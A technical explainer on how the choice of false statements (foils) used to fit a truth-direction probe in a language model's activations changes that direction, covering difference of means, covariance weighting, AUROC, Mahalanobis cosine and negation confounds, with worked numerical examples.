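# Whether a language model's truth direction stays the same when the false statements it is contrasted with change

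## What a truth direction is and what it is contrasted with

A truth direction is a vector in a large language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. True statements tend to lie towards one end of this direction and false statements towards the other. Researchers find a truth direction by giving the model two sets of sentences, recording the activations for each, and finding the direction that best separates them. One set contains true statements. The other, called the contrast class or foil, contains whatever the researcher has chosen to represent "not true". For example, a researcher can contrast "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Japan", with "Paris is not in France", or with a sentence about a city that does not exist. Each choice yields a vector, and the method does not guarantee that these vectors point the same way.

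The first attempts to find a truth direction date from 2022 and 2023. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) found a direction without any true/false labels, using the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a question. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote 6,084 sentences on six topics, each labeled true or false. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for five of the topics and tested it on the sixth, where its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Their classifier was a small neural network, so it did not yield a single direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued that a single direction was enough to separate true statements from false ones, at least for simple factual statements in large enough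 models.

Truth directions are attractive mainly because they might help detect when a model outputs a falsehood that it represents as false. Azaria and Mitchell imagined a classifier that would flag such sentences as a chatbot produced them, and Burns and colleagues wanted to identify a model's knowledge separately from its output. Lie detection is still the usual motive in recent work, such as *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026).

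A model's honest mistakes complicate labeling, because the labels record what is true in the world, which may not match what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Anyone with a map can label it false, but a model that never saw the name Bissau in training has not learned whether it is true, so a probe has nothing to find. Marks and Tegmark reduce the problem by using only easy facts. Von Klinski and colleagues ask the model each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt and discard the questions where its answer disagrees with the facts.

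### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that list. A token's activation at a given layer is the state of its list at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A sentence of five tokens produces 160 activations, one for each token at each layer, and the researcher has to choose which to use.

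Most studies take the activation at the final token, usually the full stop. In these models, a token's activation can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position can contain information about the whole sentence. To test whether it does, Marks and Tegmark gave the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced its activations, one position and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacements over the claim's last word and full stop were among those that shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", which is decent evidence that these positions hold information about the whole statement. They preferred the full stop because activations over the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself. For example, sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether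 or not they were true.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to the convention. They argue that a sentence such as "Boston is in the US" becomes true or false at "US", and that nobody has shown the signal always reaches the full stop intact. Their own probe uses every token.

The choice of layer matters at least as much. Poulis and colleagues found that, for simple factual statements, directions from early layers differ from those from late layers, so a fair comparison between two sets of false statements must use the same layer for both. For that reason, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, fixed the layer for each model and dataset before changing which statements counted as true.

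### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe scores an activation *h* by multiplying it, number by number, with a fixed vector θ, summing the products and adding a constant:

score = θ·h + b

A high score means "true". The vector θ is the truth direction. The constant b only sets the threshold between true and not true.

There are two common ways to find θ. The simpler is the difference of means. Write μ⁺ for the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ for the average activation of the contrast class; then

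θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The foil supplies half of the formula. Logistic regression takes a longer route. It converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts θ and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. With y = 1 for a true statement and y = −1 for a member of the contrast class, it minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(−y(θ·h + b)))

usually with a penalty that keeps θ small, as in the version that Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, use.

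Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different vectors for the same sentences. Marks and Tegmark describe a hypothetical model that stores truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, with the two not quite perpendicular. Logistic regression tilts θ away from the unrelated feature because the tilt separates the training sentences more cleanly. The difference of means stays on the truth direction because the feature is equally common among true and false statements and averages out. A feature that is more common in the contrast class than among the true statements would instead become part of θ. Such a feature is a confound, and most of the dispute about truth directions concerns confounds.

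### AUROC and cosine similarity

The usual score for a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 means every true statement scores above every false one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUROC of 0 means every false statement scores above every true one, so reversing the sign of the probe's vector would raise the AUROC to 1.

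AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the constant b does not affect it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted probes on plain sentences and applied them to text in chat format, where they still ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 in one model and 0.99 in another. But the scores as a whole had shifted, so the old cut-off could have mislabelled statements that the probes had ranked correctly.

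Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, regardless of which sentences they are meant to sort. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Its value is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors almost always have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so even a value of 0.3 is far larger than chance would produce.

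Two probes can have a low cosine similarity and still behave alike. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), the activations had 8,192 dimensions, but their variation was concentrated in fewer than 100. Two probes can differ greatly along the remaining dimensions and still give every sentence nearly the same score. Across pairs of datasets, ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other. A version that weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it accounted for 98%. Azizian and colleagues, using other models and tasks, also found only a moderate correlation (0.59) between ordinary cosine similarity and how well probes transferred.

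### Five foils for one true sentence

Philosophers who study contrastive questions ("why this rather than that?") call the "that" the "foil". Here, the foil is the false statement that a true statement is contrasted with. For example, the true statement "Paris is in France" can stay the same while its foil changes.

False statements are usually made by replacing the correct value in a true statement with another of the same kind, as in "Paris is in Japan". Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false sentences this way, by taking a fact from a table and swapping in the value from another row, which gives "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Such sentences are hard to tell from true ones by wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only words and short word sequences does little better than chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. But the swap does change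 how often the words occur together, since "Paris" appears with "France" much more often than with "Japan". On Marks and Tegmark's city sentences, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log-probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 assigns to the text. A direction that tracks how much the model expects the text would therefore look like a truth direction on such data.

"Paris is not in France" is also false, but it contains the familiar pairing of Paris and France. Its polarity is different too, because it contains "not". If all the false statements were negated and all the true ones were affirmative, a probe could succeed just by detecting that word. Marks and Tegmark avoid this by negating the whole dataset, so that "Paris is not in Japan" is among the true statements. But this changes the true statements along with the false ones, so an experiment of this kind never varies the false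 statements alone.

Dies and colleagues use "Norminsk is in Jamoates" as an example of a Neither statement, one with no real-world truth value for the model, because both names are invented. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who built the dataset it comes from, define Neither statements as those for which what the model has learned supports neither the statement nor its negation strongly enough to pass a threshold. It is hard to make sure that an invented name is new. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes generating names from the letter statistics of real ones, then checking place names against the GeoNames database and with web searches, but acknowledges that some may still have occurred in the training data. When true statements are contrasted with Neither statements, neither set contains false statements, and a direction could separate the two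 by responding to whether the names appeared in the model's training data.

Dies and colleagues also use the statement "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean", about the undersea town in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The town has presumably appeared in training data often enough to be familiar to the model, and the statement is correct within the cartoon. Dies and colleagues still class it as Neither because they want real-world truth as the target. It differs from "Paris is in France" in being about a fiction, and anyone who thinks that truth in a story is a sort of truth will doubt that it belongs in the contrast class.

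The last contrast is with a false answer given on instruction. Marks and Tegmark mention a text that asks for a wrong answer to the question of which country Paris is in, then continues "Paris is in Egypt". They exclude such cases from their study because they regard them as compliance with the instruction. The answer may match an ordinary false statement word for word and differ only in the text that precedes it. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that in several datasets used to train lie detectors, the instruction alone predicts whether the answer is honest. A probe trained on these datasets can therefore score well by detecting the instruction to lie.

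### Four meanings of "survives"

Suppose someone fits a truth direction by contrasting true statements with false ones like "Paris is in Japan", then replaces the false statements with different ones. Whether the direction stays the same can depend on what one measures.

*Ranking* holds if the old direction, unchanged, still scores true statements above the new false ones. AUROC measures this. It is the natural test for a lie detector, which will be used on false statements unlike those in its training set.

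*Orientation* is preserved if a direction refitted with the new false statements points the same way as the old one, as measured by cosine similarity. Even if orientation changes, the old direction can still rank true statements above the new false ones. For example, if activations had only two numbers, with true statements at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both separate them perfectly, yet they are perpendicular.

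*Labels* survive if the refitted probe classifies the same statements as true. To measure this, Dies and colleagues move a group of Neither statements from the contrast class to the true side, refit the probe, and calculate what share of the true statements that the original probe labelled true are no longer labelled true. A direction can rotate considerably before this share rises, because statements far from the decision boundary stay on the same side of it.

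A direction keeps its *effect* if adding it to the model's activations changes the output as before. Marks and Tegmark add the direction θ to the activations of a false statement and measure how far the model moves towards calling it true. They report the result as a fraction of the gap between false and true statements, so 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats the false statement as true as confidently as it does a true one. A direction can rank statements well without having a strong effect. Directions from logistic regression and from the difference of means ranked their Spanish vocabulary statements about equally well, but the difference-of-means direction usually moved the model more.

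Few studies test all four of ranking, orientation, classification accuracy and effect, and many test only one. Von Klinski et al. report only ranking. Poulis et al. and Azizian et al. report ranking and orientation, while Marks and Tegmark report classification accuracy and effect. Ying et al. report ranking, orientation and effect, and they also warn against reading too much into a failure of ranking. If a direction fails to rank true statements above a new set of false ones, that vector was too narrow, but another vector fitted against both the old and new sets might still rank the true statements above each.

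## How changing the false set moves the direction

With the difference of means, the effect of a new foil is easy to work out. Let μ⁺ be the average activation of the true statements, μ⁻ the average of the old foil and ν⁻ the average of the new one. The old direction is μ⁺ − μ⁻ and the new one is μ⁺ − ν⁻, so

θ_new = θ_old + (μ⁻ − ν⁻)

Replacing one false set with another changes the direction by the old set's average activation minus the new set's. The average for the true statements cancels out. Two false sets with the same average activation therefore give the same direction, however different their sentences look. If the sets differ on average in anything the model represents, such as topic or sentence length, replacing one with the other adds that difference to the direction.

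The two sides of a contrast tend to differ in many ways at once. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) builds contrasts for steering a model from one word towards another. It lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as properties that often vary along with the intended one. To limit these differences, it applies several filters, one of which drops any contrast whose two sides differ in length by more than two tokens. About 130 of the 500 candidates for each pair of words pass all the filters.

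### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one measuring truth and the other familiarity, meaning how well the model knows the names in the sentence from its training data. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that true statements average (1, 1) and that ordinary falsehoods such as "Paris is in Japan", which are equally familiar, average (−1, 1). Assume also that statements about invented entities average (0, −1), because they are unfamiliar and neither true nor false. Individual statements scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 on each axis.

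Contrasting the true statements with ordinary falsehoods gives the direction (2, 0), which has a truth component of 2 and no familiarity component. Contrasting them with invented-entity statements gives (1, 2), so the truth component halves and the familiarity component rises to 2. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 2/(2 × √5), or 0.45.

To see what this does to ranking, one needs the AUROC of each direction. For scores that follow a bell curve within each class,

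AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2)

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within a class, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This is a textbook result, which Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, apply to probes. Under (2, 0), true statements score 2 on average and ordinary falsehoods −2, with a standard deviation of 2. The SNR is 2 and the AUROC about 0.92. Under (1, 2), the averages are 3 and 1, the standard deviation is √5, and the AUROC is about 0.74.

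Changing the false statements degrades the (1, 2) probe's labels more than its ranking. A natural threshold for the probe is midway between the averages of the two classes it was trained on. True statements average 3 and invented-entity statements average −2, so the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary falsehoods average 1, which is above the threshold, and the probe labels about 59% of them true. It labels "Paris is in Japan" true because the names are familiar.

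| Foil used for fitting | Direction | Cosine with (2, 0) | AUROC against ordinary falsehoods | AUROC against invented-entity statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary falsehoods | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Invented-entity statements | (1, 2) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Equal mix | (1.5, 1) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Equal mix, covariance-weighted | (1.54, 0.92) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The pure truth direction separates true statements from invented-entity statements with an AUROC of only 0.76, because it ignores familiarity, which separates the two groups better than truth does. The direction (1, 2) has a higher AUROC on this contrast, so someone who judged directions by that score alone would prefer it.

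An equal mix of the two foils has its average at (−0.5, 0) and gives the direction (1.5, 1), a compromise that does fairly well on both contrasts. The direction is pure truth when the foil's average familiarity matches that of the true statements, which variety alone does not ensure. For example, mixing the invented-entity statements with an equal number of unusually familiar sentences at (0, 3) would give a foil average of (0, 1) and a direction of (1, 0), which is pure truth again, even though neither half matches the true statements in familiarity. Marks and Tegmark use the same reasoning when they train on pairs of datasets in which a feature other than truth correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other.

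### What covariance weighting can and cannot correct

The last row of the table uses linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of a covariance matrix:

θ_LDA = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Σ measures how much each number varies around its class average and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy numbers and uses the correlations between numbers to cancel noise. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes, so most of what follows applies to it too.

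With the mixed foil, the weighting raises the direction's cosine with pure truth slightly, from 0.83 to 0.86. Ordinary falsehoods and invented-entity statements differ greatly in familiarity. The method treats this variation within the foil as noise and shifts weight from familiarity to truth.

Covariance weighting does not help when the invented-entity foil is used alone. Each class then has the same unit noise on both axes, so Σ is the identity matrix and the direction stays at (1, 2). The weighting uses only variation within the classes, but the confound is a difference between them, so the formula cannot separate familiarity from truth. More data would not fix this, because the confound is in the class averages themselves.

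The weighting can even make a direction more dependent on the false statements used to fit it. Suppose that the noise in truth and the noise in familiarity have a correlation of 0.5. Linear discriminant analysis against ordinary falsehoods now gives a direction proportional to (2, −1). Subtracting some familiarity cancels part of the noise in truth, so AUROC on ordinary falsehoods rises from 0.92 to 0.95. But under (2, −1) the average true statement and the average invented-entity statement both score 1, so AUROC against invented-entity statements is 0.5, compared with 0.76 for the unweighted direction.

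Familiarity in this case is a suppressor variable, a feature that improves a prediction without being informative about the answer on its own. In a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization*, blood pressure predicts a disease but also rises with age, which does not itself predict the disease. A good model therefore gives age a weight to correct for its effect on blood pressure. Similarly, a large weight on familiarity in a logistic-regression probe does not show that the false statements in its training set were less familiar than the true ones.

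Marks and Tegmark apply covariance weighting only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and otherwise use the plain difference of means. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) offers some support for this caution, although it moved probes between language models rather than between sets of false statements. Alpman and Altun adjusted a probe in small steps from full covariance weighting to none. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the last step lowered AUROC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 and raised it on other models only from 0.81 to 0.82. On a set of safe and unsafe prompts, the difference of means reached 0.97 on other models, against 0.91 for logistic regression. Alpman and Altun attribute this gap to features with little variance, which weakly regularised probes amplify.

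### Comparing directions in thousands of dimensions

A cosine of 0.45 is easy to interpret in two dimensions but not in thousands, because activations hardly vary along many of the coordinates.

Two probes can rank sentences almost identically even when their cosine similarity is only about 0.1. For example, they might share a truth component of length 1, while each also has its own random weights, with a total length of 3, spread over thousands of other coordinates. The random parts are almost perpendicular to each other, so the cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + 9). But if activations have a standard deviation of about 1 along truth and only 0.01 along those other coordinates, the random weights barely affect the ranking.

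In real models, too, directions with low cosine similarity can give similar results. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) concerns directions for human preferences, not truth, but the geometry is the same. The directions from two separate halves of a group of 941 people had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92. One half's direction predicted the other half's choices almost as accurately as that half's own direction (67.0% against 67.2%). Ying and colleagues found that truth probes from most pairs of datasets had cosine similarities near zero, including a pair where the probe from one dataset reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the other.

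The weighted version that they use instead is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probe vectors u and v it is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

where Σ is now the covariance of all the test statements, true and false together. Coordinates that barely vary contribute almost nothing. The formula is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, which is perhaps the easiest way to think of it.

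Ying and colleagues used the Mahalanobis cosine to compare each transferred probe with a reference probe trained on the second dataset. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer (an R² of 0.98), against 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte extended the test to three models, several layers and 24 datasets, some of them unrelated to truth. R² for the Mahalanobis cosine stayed above 0.93 throughout, while R² for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06.

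The follow-up also explains why the relationship is nearly linear. AUROC is an S-shaped function of the SNR, as the formula above shows. When the best possible probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is approximately SNR/√(4 + SNR²), which is also S-shaped. The two curves level off in similar ways, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, with a slope of about 0.56 in the middle.

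The line is less reliable outside those conditions. When the reference direction was a difference of means, R² fell to 0.79. In simulations it fell to 0.84 with very unequal class sizes and to 0.67 with poorly separated classes. The two-axis example has poorly separated classes. On true statements and ordinary falsehoods, (2, 0) and (1, 2) have a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.58, so the line would predict an AUROC of about 0.83 for (1, 2), but the actual value is 0.74.

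Computing the Mahalanobis cosine requires labelled statements from the second dataset, and anyone who has those can compute the AUROC directly. The Mahalanobis cosine is still useful for studying foils because it can show whether a low ordinary cosine reflects a change that matters for the scores or just different weights on coordinates that hardly vary.

The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes depends on which statements are used to estimate the covariance matrix Σ. Familiarity, for example, could easily vary little among true statements and ordinary falsehoods but a great deal once statements about invented entities are added. Two probes that weight familiarity very differently would then have a cosine near 1 on city facts but disagree on invented cities. A high cosine therefore shows only that two directions agree on the statements used to estimate Σ, so a study that reports one should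 specify those statements.

### What a clean swap holds fixed

To attribute a change in direction to the false set, a researcher has to keep the true statements, the layer, the token, the number of statements and the fitting method the same. The true statements matter because a change in their average moves the direction, just as a change in the false set's average does.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of contrast can matter. It studies probes trained to detect deception using pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. In Gemma-2-9B, the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, while layer accounted for 2.7%, the dataset of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. The honest instruction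 changed along with the deceptive one, so these results don't isolate the effect of changing only the false side. The shares also depend on the range of layers and datasets tested. Still, the results suggest that the choice of contrast deserves more care than the choice of layer.

The city dataset that Dies and colleagues use has 1,358 affirmative false statements but only 350 affirmative fictional ones. A direction fitted against the fictional statements would be noisier for that reason alone, which would lower its cosine similarity with any other direction. Randomly sampling 350 of the false statements removes the imbalance.

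Even with equal samples, two fits with the same foil give different vectors, and the difference can be large. If we add 4,094 coordinates of pure noise to the two-axis example, each with a standard deviation of 1, and fit the difference of means to 500 statements per class, the squared errors in the averages sum to about 16 over all coordinates. The squared length of the real direction (2, 0) is only 4. Two fits on separate samples of true statements and ordinary falsehoods would therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.20.

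When only the false set changes, both directions are computed from the same true statements, so they contain the same error in μ⁺ and look more alike. With the same 500 true statements, the expected cosine is about 0.60 if the ordinary falsehoods are redrawn and about 0.49 if they are replaced with invented-entity statements. The right baseline for 0.49 is therefore 0.60. Comparing 0.49 with 1 would greatly exaggerate the effect of changing the false set, and comparing it with 0.20 would hide the effect completely.

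One can also correct for the noise by fitting each direction twice, on separate halves of the data, and dividing the cosine between directions for different foils by the square root of the product of the two within-foil cosines, each taken between the two fits for one foil. With separate samples throughout, the example gives 0.096/√(0.196 × 0.234), which recovers the noise-free value of 0.45. Alpman and Altun use this kind of correction, called split-half disattenuation, in their study of transfer between models.

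Directions estimated from real activations are more stable than in this example, because most of the variation in real activations lies along relatively few directions. For most of the 36 datasets in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a difference-of-means vector from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs were enough for 0.95. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs. Probes that need iterative training can be much less stable. In the preference study, ten training runs that differed only in their random seed gave directions with cosines between 0.68 and 0.97 after 1,500 steps. After 10,000 steps the cosines were all above 0.999, so someone who stopped early could have mistaken unfinished training for several distinct directions.

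Stability under resampling is no evidence that a direction represents truth. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which studies directions for chemical properties, makes this point about its own results. Refitting on 100 resampled training sets gave nearly identical directions for almost every property, which shows that the directions are robust but not that they are free of confounds. With enough data, the direction (1, 2) would also be perfectly reproducible, even though most of it is familiarity.

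### Moving statements to the true side

In the baseline used by Dies and colleagues, true statements are contrasted with false, invented and fictional statements, plus some random vectors. Their relabelling test moves a group, such as the statements about invented entities, from the not-true class to the true class. This changes the averages of both classes, not just the one contrasted with true statements. The comparison is otherwise well controlled, since the hyperparameters and train-test split stay the same throughout.

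In the two-axis example, a false set with equal numbers of ordinary falsehoods and invented-entity statements gives the direction (1.5, 1). Removing the invented-entity statements gives (2, 0), which has a cosine of 0.83 with the starting direction. Moving them to the true side instead, in equal numbers with the true statements, gives (1.5, −1), and the cosine with the starting direction falls to 0.38. The familiarity component changes sign because half of the statements labelled "true" now have unfamiliar names, so such names count towards "true".

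Class sizes change as well. In the city data, Dies and colleagues have 2,768 true statements and 1,752 invented-entity statements of one type. Moving the invented-entity statements into the "true" class raises its share of the whole dataset from about 28% to 46%. To control for such side effects, they move the random vectors instead, which shows how much the probe changes when the added material has no meaning. This check is useful, but the match is imperfect because there are only 891 random vectors.

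The average true statement stays on the "true" side even after this rotation, because its score under (1.5, −1) is 0.5, which is above the midpoint of −0.875 between the two classes. So the low rate of lost labels that Dies and colleagues found for their probes does not rule out a large rotation.

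## Negated and compound statements

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value without changing its names, so "Paris is not in France" is false but keeps the familiar pairing of Paris and France. Negation can therefore separate truth from association (how closely the model connects the two names), which ordinary false statements such as "Paris is in Japan" cannot do.

| Statement | True? | Polarity | City paired with its own country? |
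|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Affirmative | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | Affirmative | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Negated | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | Negated | No |

Truth and association agree in the affirmative rows, so a probe trained on affirmative statements can use either one. They disagree in the negated rows, where a probe that relies on association will score false statements above true ones.

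Much like association, the probability a model assigns to a text tends to be higher for true statements when they are affirmative and for false statements when they are negated. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between truth and log-probability is 0.85 for affirmative city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about Spanish vocabulary, the correlations are 0.95 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.

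### Probes that failed on negations

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probes for LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements. They used activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of the model's 60 layers. On scientific facts, a topic absent from the probes' training data, the probes were 81–83% accurate. On negated versions of such facts, they were 37–41% accurate, worse than guessing. On statements about companies, negation lowered accuracy from 72–77% to 43–56%.

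Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not more widely. They suggested "true and contains no negation" as one candidate. A probe that tracked this property would classify every negated statement as false and score about 50%, because about half of the negated statements were true. The probes scored clearly lower than that on negated facts, so they must have partly reversed the order of true and false statements, as they would if they relied on association.

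A second test added 550 negated company statements to the training data and tested again on the negated facts. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60%, even though the training data now included the affirmative versions of those facts. Training on negated facts and testing on negated companies gave 57% to 63%. These results are weaker evidence against truth directions than they appear, because the 550 negations made up only about 3% of the training data, alongside about 16,000 statements from the seven affirmative datasets.

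### Opposed, perpendicular and aligned directions

Marks and Tegmark used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, without using the true/false labels. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, true and false city statements separated along one direction when the statements were affirmative and along the opposite direction when they were negated. The two directions were roughly perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned in later layers.

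Number comparisons showed a similar change between models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false "x is larger than y" statements was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the direction was the same for both.

Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features. One correlates with truth in both datasets, while the other correlates with truth positively in one dataset and negatively in the other. The datasets separate along a shared direction if the first feature accounts for most of the variation, along opposite directions if the second does, and possibly along perpendicular directions if both are prominent. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the second feature is "close association" for cities. For numbers, an obvious candidate is whether the first number is larger, which makes "larger than" statements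 true and "smaller than" statements false.

On this account, training on both datasets should cancel the inconsistent feature and give a direction that works more widely. Consistent with this, adding negated statements about cities to affirmative ones raised average accuracy on other datasets, although most of the gain was on negated Spanish vocabulary, so it may partly reflect training on sentences with "not". Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also helped, which is better evidence because number comparisons look nothing like the sentences in the other test sets.

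### A general term and a polarity term

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea into a formula. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation over the statement's dataset, with separate averages for affirmative and negated statements on the same topic. The label τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both polarities. Along the polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P, true affirmative statements score higher than false ones, but negated statements have the opposite order.

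The product τp is 1 for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for the two sentences about Japan, so it matches the last column of the table above. On these sentences, t_P cannot be distinguished from a direction for association, the feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed. It also differs from a direction that detects the word "not", which could not separate true affirmative statements from false ones.

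For affirmative statements p = 1, so the average true statement is at μ + t_G + t_P and the average false one at μ − t_G − t_P. The difference of means is

θ_affirmative = 2t_G + 2t_P

Affirmative training data cannot separate the two terms, because τ and τp are the same number for every statement in it. A better fitting method would not help. For negated statements p = −1, and the same calculation gives

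θ_negated = 2t_G − 2t_P

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, with each kind equally common among the true and the false ones, averages the two:

θ_balanced = 2t_G

If a share q of each class is affirmative, the direction is 2t_G + 2(2q − 1)t_P. At q = 0.97, roughly the share in Levinstein and Herrmann's second test, the coefficient of t_P is still about 1.9, compared with 2 for purely affirmative data. Their probes were nonlinear neural networks, which could partly compensate for this, but the formula makes their small improvement unsurprising.

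The formula also answers the question about foils directly. Suppose the true statements are all like "Paris is in France". With "Paris is in Japan" as the foil, the direction is 2t_G + 2t_P. With "Paris is not in France" as the foil, the polarity term cancels, because association is the same on both sides. But the averages μ no longer cancel, and the direction becomes

θ = 2t_G + (μ_affirmative − μ_negated)

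Changing the false statements in this way removes one confound, association, from the direction but adds another, the average difference between sentences with and without "not". If this difference, t_G and t_P are all perpendicular to one another, the direction still ranks "Paris is not in Japan" above "Paris is not in France". But if the difference is also longer than 2t_G, the average false affirmative statement will score higher than the average true negated one. Only a design with all four kinds of sentence (true and false, affirmative and negated) removes both confounds.

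Bürger and colleagues estimated t_G and t_P by least squares from layer 12 activations of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using statements on six topics in affirmative and negated form. On topics left out of the fit, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements well. The direction t_P did well on affirmative statements but got almost every negated one wrong. They then built a classifier, TTPD, which projects each activation onto t_G and adjusts the threshold for polarity and sentence length. TTPD was 93.9% accurate on unseen topics, and ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced data reached 94.5%, so balancing the training data seems to matter more than using TTPD.

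One could equally describe the plane that t_G and t_P span with a truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues prefer t_G and t_P because true and false number comparisons separate along t_G but hardly at all along t_P. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a reader asked whether t_G might itself be a combination of other features, which could no longer occur together on, say, French text. The reply was that the experiments could not rule this out, but that t_G had worked on a variety of topics and statement types.

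The evidence that truth takes up just two dimensions is more limited than the title of Bürger and colleagues' paper suggests. They centred the activations in each dataset, averaged them separately for true and false statements, and counted the significant principal components of these averages. For affirmative statements, one component explained about 60% of the variance. When they added negated statements, two components were significant, with cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93 to t_G and t_P. But the true and false averages of a balanced, centred dataset are equal and opposite, so six affirmative topics supply only six independent vectors. About 40% of the variance among those six lies outside the first component and could include directions specific to a topic. True and false city statements remained linearly separable even after Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P from the activations.

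### A stage of processing?

A direction fitted to affirmative statements ranks negated ones according to the sign of a simple product:

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, true negated statements score higher on average than false ones. If t_P is longer, the false ones score higher. If they are equally long, the affirmative and negated directions are perpendicular and the probe does no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark saw opposed, perpendicular and aligned directions across layers, as one would expect if t_P starts out longer than t_G and ends up shorter.

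Poulis and colleagues measured this change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer and tested them on negated ones, without instructing the model to assess the statements. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way ranked both affirmative and negated statements correctly.

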